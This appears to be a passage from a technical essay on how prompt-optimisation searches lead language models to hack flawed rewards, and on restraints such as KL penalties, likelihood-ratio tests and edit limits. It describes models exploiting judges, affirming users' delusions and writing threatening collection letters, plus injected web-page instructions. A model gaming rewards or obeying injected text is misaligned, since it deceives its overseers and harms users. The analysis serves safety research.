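People can read a changed prompt, which gives it a clear advantage over changed weights. Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same faulty rewards. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit in plain English. Trained models with similar rates of hacking mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. When the researchers had a language model delete the offending instructions, hacking fell and true performance generally improved, because the prompts also contained useful advice.

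The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because the researchers chose tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so a developer has a reason to choose reinforcement learning even though its results are less readable. The prompts also didn't reveal all the hacking. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the search didn't need to add an instruction to leave it out. Deleting the main description of an exploit from a prompt sometimes left other phrases that still caused some hacking.

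Those prompts were easy to condemn because they described something plainly wrong, such as telling trusting users that their delusions are true. The preamble in Wahi's contract system is harder to fault, because an instruction to explain each defect in standard terms looks like good professional practice. A reviewer who didn't know the judge's preferences would probably approve it. The agent's unchanged precision showed that the gain was empty, which nobody could have learned by reading the prompt.

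Wahi's records also show how hard it is to predict an edit's effect by reading it. His system had a language model review each proposed edit before testing it. Across roughly fifty rounds, six edits passed this review and then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing caught those six because they lowered the score, but it would have kept an edit that exploited a flaw in the score, since such an edit raises it.

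The invoice firm would also have trouble spotting a harmful prompt by reading it. "Write like an impatient debt collector" is an obvious warning sign, but a search might return "be firm, and state clearly what will happen if the customer does not pay". That is a reasonable instruction, and no reader can tell from it whether the model will write threats 1% of the time or 30%. The harmful prompt that Agrawal and colleagues found by reversing GEPA's score also read like a correct description of its task.

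The readability and honesty of a prompt are also hard to measure. *PrefPO* reports that its prompts are cleaner than those of other optimisers and hack their criteria less. It suggests that comparing two outputs is more reliable than scoring one, and that exploits have less chance to build up because each round rewrites only the losing prompt. But its 16 human raters agreed poorly on which prompts were clean, and the hacking measure relied on a single language-model judge, which could miss some hacking.

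*Reflection in the Dark* raises a different objection, to the search itself rather than its result. GEPA doesn't label its edits with the cause of failure they are meant to address, so a person who can read every version of a prompt may still not know why each change was made. Soft prompts and strings found by gradient methods have no readable text to review.

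## Can the search over contexts be anchored as well?

Reading a prompt found by search often won't reveal what it does, so a developer needs other ways to keep the search from going wrong. Some limit the contexts the search may try, and others constrain the outputs or the model itself.

### Sampling contexts and counting them

The simplest restraint is to draw contexts from a trusted distribution instead of letting the search write them in response to scores. If the developer draws m contexts, draws n outputs from each and keeps the best output, any event A is at most mn times as likely as it would be with one context and one output drawn the same way.

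That bound is an average over searches, but most developers want one prompt to reuse. By Markov's inequality, if A has probability P(A) across the trusted distribution, the share of contexts that produce A more than a fraction t of the time is at most P(A)/t. If P(A) is 5 × 10^−7, at most one context in 20,000 produces A more than 1% of the time, so a developer who picks the best of 20 contexts has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting such a context. To show with 95% confidence that P(A) is this low, a tester needs about six million context-output pairs with no instance of A.

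The count has to include every context tried. A team that runs a 20-context search every week and keeps the year's best context has sampled 1,040 contexts, which raises the limit on that chance to about 5%. The count also includes abandoned runs, because dropping runs that scored badly is a form of selection.

The trusted distribution could be the prompts a language model writes from a task description, provided somebody tests the resulting outputs. Chen's search, which wrote each candidate from scratch, matched GEPA's average score, so the loss of capability may be small, but on other tasks it looks large. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", documents of instructions that an agent reads before a task. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% without a skill and 43.2% with one that a model wrote in a single attempt. A search that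 revised the skill using records of earlier runs reached 80.7%. Choosing the best of many single attempts might have closed some of that gap, but the comparison included only one.

### Penalising drift in the prompts

A softer restraint lets the search favour high-scoring prompts but charges it for moving away from a reference distribution. In *Align-Pro*, Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) analyse a system in which one language model, the prompter, rewrites each request x as a new prompt x′, and a second model with frozen weights answers x′. Training changes only the prompter. Write ρ0(x′|x) for the prompter's distribution before training and ρ(x′|x) for its distribution afterwards. Training maximises the average of

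R(x, x′) − λ · log [ ρ(x′|x) / ρ0(x′|x) ],

where R(x, x′) is the average reward of the frozen model's replies to x′. The second term averages to λ times the KL divergence of the trained prompter from the original one, so λ sets the price of drift. The best possible prompter is

ρ*(x′|x) = ρ0(x′|x) · exp( R(x, x′)/λ ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this formula makes no prompt more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was before training. Because the model that answers the prompts is frozen, no output becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was with the untrained prompter either. This factor is about 148 for λ = 0.2 and about 485 million for λ = 0.05.

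For the invoice firm, suppose the untrained prompter writes the debt-collector prompt one time in a thousand. That prompt earns an average reward of 0.9 and leads to threats 30% of the time, while the prompter's other prompts earn an average of 0.3 and lead to threats 1% of the time.

| λ | Share of debt-collector prompts | Drift of the prompter, in nats | Threats in single drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
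| No training | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.04 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 1.4 | 9.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 6.8 | 30% |

Reducing λ fourfold takes the firm from nearly ordinary behaviour to the full effect of the bad prompt. The developer can't tell in advance which λ is safe, because that depends on the bad prompt's reward.

Trivedi and colleagues also bound how much reward this approach gives up compared with fine-tuning the answering model itself. Let J be the average reward and r_max the largest possible reward. Then

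J(fine-tuned model) − J(best prompter) ≤ r_max · (D1 + D2) − λ · KL(ρ*‖ρ0).

D1 and D2 are total variation distances, which measure the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. D1 compares the fine-tuned model with the frozen one. D2 compares the frozen model's replies to the original request with its replies to the untrained prompter's version of that request. The last term is a credit for optimising the prompter.

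This bound concerns capability and gives no assurance about safety. It is also loose. With r_max = 1, D1 = 0.4, D2 = 0.2 and the credit from the λ = 0.1 row above (0.14), it still allows the prompter to fall short by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering λ doesn't increase the credit indefinitely, because the firm's prompter can drift by at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at which point it always writes the debt-collector prompt. At λ = 0.01 the credit is therefore at most 0.07.

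In the experiments, small prompters rewrote requests for frozen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the replies with those the same models gave to the original requests. It preferred the replies to the rewritten requests in 11 of 12 comparisons and judged the other a tie. The experiments didn't include an untrained prompter, so we can't tell how much the training added. They measured average reward, its variance and win rates, none of which would reveal a rare harmful reply.

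The penalty suits a prompter that writes a new prompt for each request. If the developer instead uses one long prompt for all of them, the KL divergence is again that prompt's entire surprisal.

### Comparing each reply under two prompts

A developer can also let the search return any prompt and check the replies. Software computes the probability of each finished reply under the searched prompt and under the ordinary one, and rejects the reply if

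log p(y|x*) − log p(y|x0) > c.

An output with probability 0.5 under x* and 10^−12 under x0 has a log-ratio of 27 nats, so a test with c = 6.9 rejects it. An accepted output can be at most about 1,000 (e^6.9) times as likely as it was under x0, and the same limit applies to any event made up of such outputs. If software redraws after each rejection, for up to T draws in total, the limit becomes 1,000 × T. The test thus restores the guarantee of selection under x0, even though the prompt came from an unrestricted search.

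The raw probability of a reply is useless for this purpose. A 300-token reminder with a surprisal of two nats per token has a probability of about 10^−260, whether it is courteous or threatening. A threshold low enough to accept any normal reminder would also accept most threatening ones. Using the ratio largely cancels out the improbability of one particular wording.

The test measures how unusual a reply is, not how bad. A correct proof with probability 0.5 under x* and 10^−12 under x0 has the same log-ratio as the threat, so the test rejects both. It can also reject ordinary replies. In the experiments by Melamed and colleagues, a typical reply to an instruction about star formation was 16.3 nats less likely under a harmless paraphrase. If the paraphrase were x0 and the instruction x*, the test would reject that reply at a limit of 6.9 nats. Developers could reduce this problem by averaging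 p(y|x0) over a hundred ordinary wordings of the prompt. A reply's reference probability would then be at least one hundredth of its probability under any of those wordings, a difference of at most 4.6 nats.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, built a working test of this type, called VALID, to keep chatbots on topic. Its reference is a small "guide" model trained on text from the permitted subject. The guide never sees the prompt, so its probability G(y) for a reply is the same whatever the user types. Software draws a reply of N tokens from the main model and accepts it if the main model's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's. After T rejections the system declines to answer. For every possible prompt, the probability of returning y is then at most

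2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The allowance grows with length because small differences accumulate even in good answers. If the main model gives each token of a good answer twice the guide's probability, the ratio is about a thousand after 10 tokens and 10^30 after 100. A fixed allowance would therefore reject long answers, even good ones. But an allowance that grows with length protects less against long bad answers. At 0.1 nats per token, it reaches 30 nats over 300 tokens, which would let through the 27-nat example.

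The test reduced capability considerably. Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model, with a guide trained on medical questions. They adjusted k to put a ceiling on the probability of every text in a set of off-topic answers, under any prompt. They counted a medical question as correct only if the main model got it right and the test accepted the reference answer. The score was 73.4% without the test, 66.7% with a ceiling of 10^−5 and 47.7% with a ceiling of 10^−10.

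Those ceilings apply to each exact text, but a model can word the same unwanted answer in a vast number of ways. By the earlier estimate, there are about 2 × 10^17 typical 20-token passages, so a ceiling of 10^−10 on each one puts no useful limit on their total probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the bound over everything forbidden. They also point out that the guide scores a reply without its question. "Once a year" may be a good answer about tax returns but a terrible one about showers. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The method therefore restricts a model's subject matter better than its conduct, since a threatening letter about an unpaid invoice is still on topic.

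### Limits on text and limits on behaviour

Many prompt optimisers limit how much the prompt text itself can change. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) compares such limits to a trust region, which in numerical optimisation is the area around the current point that the next step must stay within. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) describes an optimiser called CAPO that penalises long prompts. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) penalises a soft prompt when one of its vectors moves more than a set distance from its counterpart in a written template.

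A one-line edit can defeat any of the limits on written text. If the search changes "Write a courteous reminder" to "Write a threatening reminder", it replaces one word and adds no length, but nearly every letter the model writes becomes a threat. The way software counts edits can make a limit on them even weaker. *DUET* (2026) counts each unbroken block of changed tokens as one edit, so replacing an entire prompt could count as one. It also exempts the first update so that a search can start from an empty prompt.

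The SkillOpt experiments show how little an edit limit restricts a search. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% on SpreadsheetBench when Yang and colleagues allowed one edit per step, 78.2% with up to 16, and 75.7% with no limit. The finished skills came from only one to four accepted edits. Yang and colleagues used the limit to keep the search stable, and it may well be useful for that.

Wahi adds that a limit on each round doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. He recommends recording the cumulative change to a prompt and measuring its effect on behaviour on a separate set of test inputs.

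To limit behaviour directly, the developer chooses a set of tasks and measures d, the average KL divergence of the model's outputs under the new prompt from its outputs under the original one. Pinsker's inequality then implies that no event's overall probability changes by more than √(d/2). The average of a quantity with range M can therefore change by at most M times that amount. For the scoring error, this gives the earlier bound of M·√(d/2), which is 0.1 when M = 1 and d = 0.02. An edit count can't replace d in this formula, because a single edit can cause any amount of drift.

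The same inequality limits improvement. With d = 0.02, a success rate can't rise by more than 10 percentage points. The gain of 38.9 points on SpreadsheetBench therefore required a drift of at least 2 × 0.389², or 0.30 nats. If the limit on drift is loose enough to allow that gain, it also allows the average scoring error to grow by up to 0.389 when M = 1.

Like any limit on average KL divergence, a small d still allows rare disasters. With d = 0.02, an event with probability 10^−12 could rise to about one in a thousand, and a developer who estimated d from a hundred replies would have a 90% chance of not seeing it. Limiting the probability ratio for each reply would guard better against rare events.

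The developer also has to measure d from a fixed starting point. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, measuring drift from the original model instead of from the previous step. If each new prompt could drift 0.02 nats from the last one, about 14 edits could take a behaviour from 1% of replies to 99%.

Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of how much limiting a model's behaviour reduces its task accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a test with a Qwen model and malicious responses, in which ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 29.6% of the time. A weak KL penalty reduced this to 26.3% and lowered task accuracy by 0.7 points. The strongest penalty reduced it to 3.6% but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. A method that penalised only drift linked to the unwanted trait reduced it to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. If that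 carries over to prompts, limiting one known harm would reduce accuracy much less than limiting all change, but the developer would have to know which harm to look for.

### Making bad outputs rarer in the model itself

If training makes a model unable to produce a bad output, a search over prompts can't elicit it. This is hard to achieve with ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces one during training. As bad outputs become rarer, training does less to suppress them.

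Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe, published in October 2025. It uses a second language model to look for bad outputs. Given the main model's current distribution p and a reward r, the second model learns to approximate the distribution

σ(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp( −β · r(x, y) ),

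which favours outputs that are bad but that the main model is still relatively likely to produce. The number β controls how strongly it favours low rewards. Each training step then does two things to the main model. It makes high-reward replies more likely, as usual, and it lowers the probability of the bad replies that the second model found. A weight α sets the strength of the second part.

In a toy experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 continued the words "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly lowered that probability, then lowered it only slightly more. RePULSe kept lowering it, with nearly the same average reward.

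The larger experiments trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe generally balanced average reward and bad outputs better than the alternatives, with half as many updates to the main model because the second model used half the samples.

The researchers also attacked the trained models with a search over contexts. For each of ten held-out requests, a gradient-guided search spent 250 rounds optimising a ten-token suffix. They then drew 1,000 replies and counted the attack as successful if any fell below the reward threshold for bad outputs. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, although for the billion-parameter model it did so only at higher values of α. Ten requests are a small sample. The same reward model defined bad outputs in both training and testing, so neither would catch a harmful reply that it rated highly.

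The mixture picture suggests only modest protection against a determined search. In the example based on the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, making a bad source a thousand times rarer added only 0.7 of a sentence to the prompt length sufficient to bring it out. RePULSe may do better because it also trains on adversarial prompts, but its effect on contexts unlike those prompts depends on how well the training generalises.

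Zhao and colleagues expect the second model to have more difficulty if the main model rarely produces bad outputs, which is likely true of a well-trained frontier model. The second model is also a hazard, because training makes it good at producing harmful text and somebody could steal or misuse it.

*RAISED* (2026) trains a model to ignore text that an outsider inserted into its context. The model learns to match the base model's output distribution on the clean context, so the clean context serves as an anchor inside the model. This could help an agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions, but it doesn't help when the developer adopts a searched prompt, because the model is supposed to follow the developer's instructions.

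### Which restraints have been tried on current models?

Edit limits have had the most testing on recent models. Yang and colleagues ran their optimiser on seven models, including GPT-5.5, and inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Those experiments measured task success, not whether the limits prevented harm. The tests of Align-Pro and VALID used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and those of RePULSe used models with at most 1 billion.

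For prompt search, the other restraints are still proposals. Apparently, no one has published a trial on a current model that counts sampled contexts against a measured P(A), rejects replies by comparing x* with x0, or holds a prompt search to a fixed d. Testing any of them would require access to the model's probabilities or millions of test replies.
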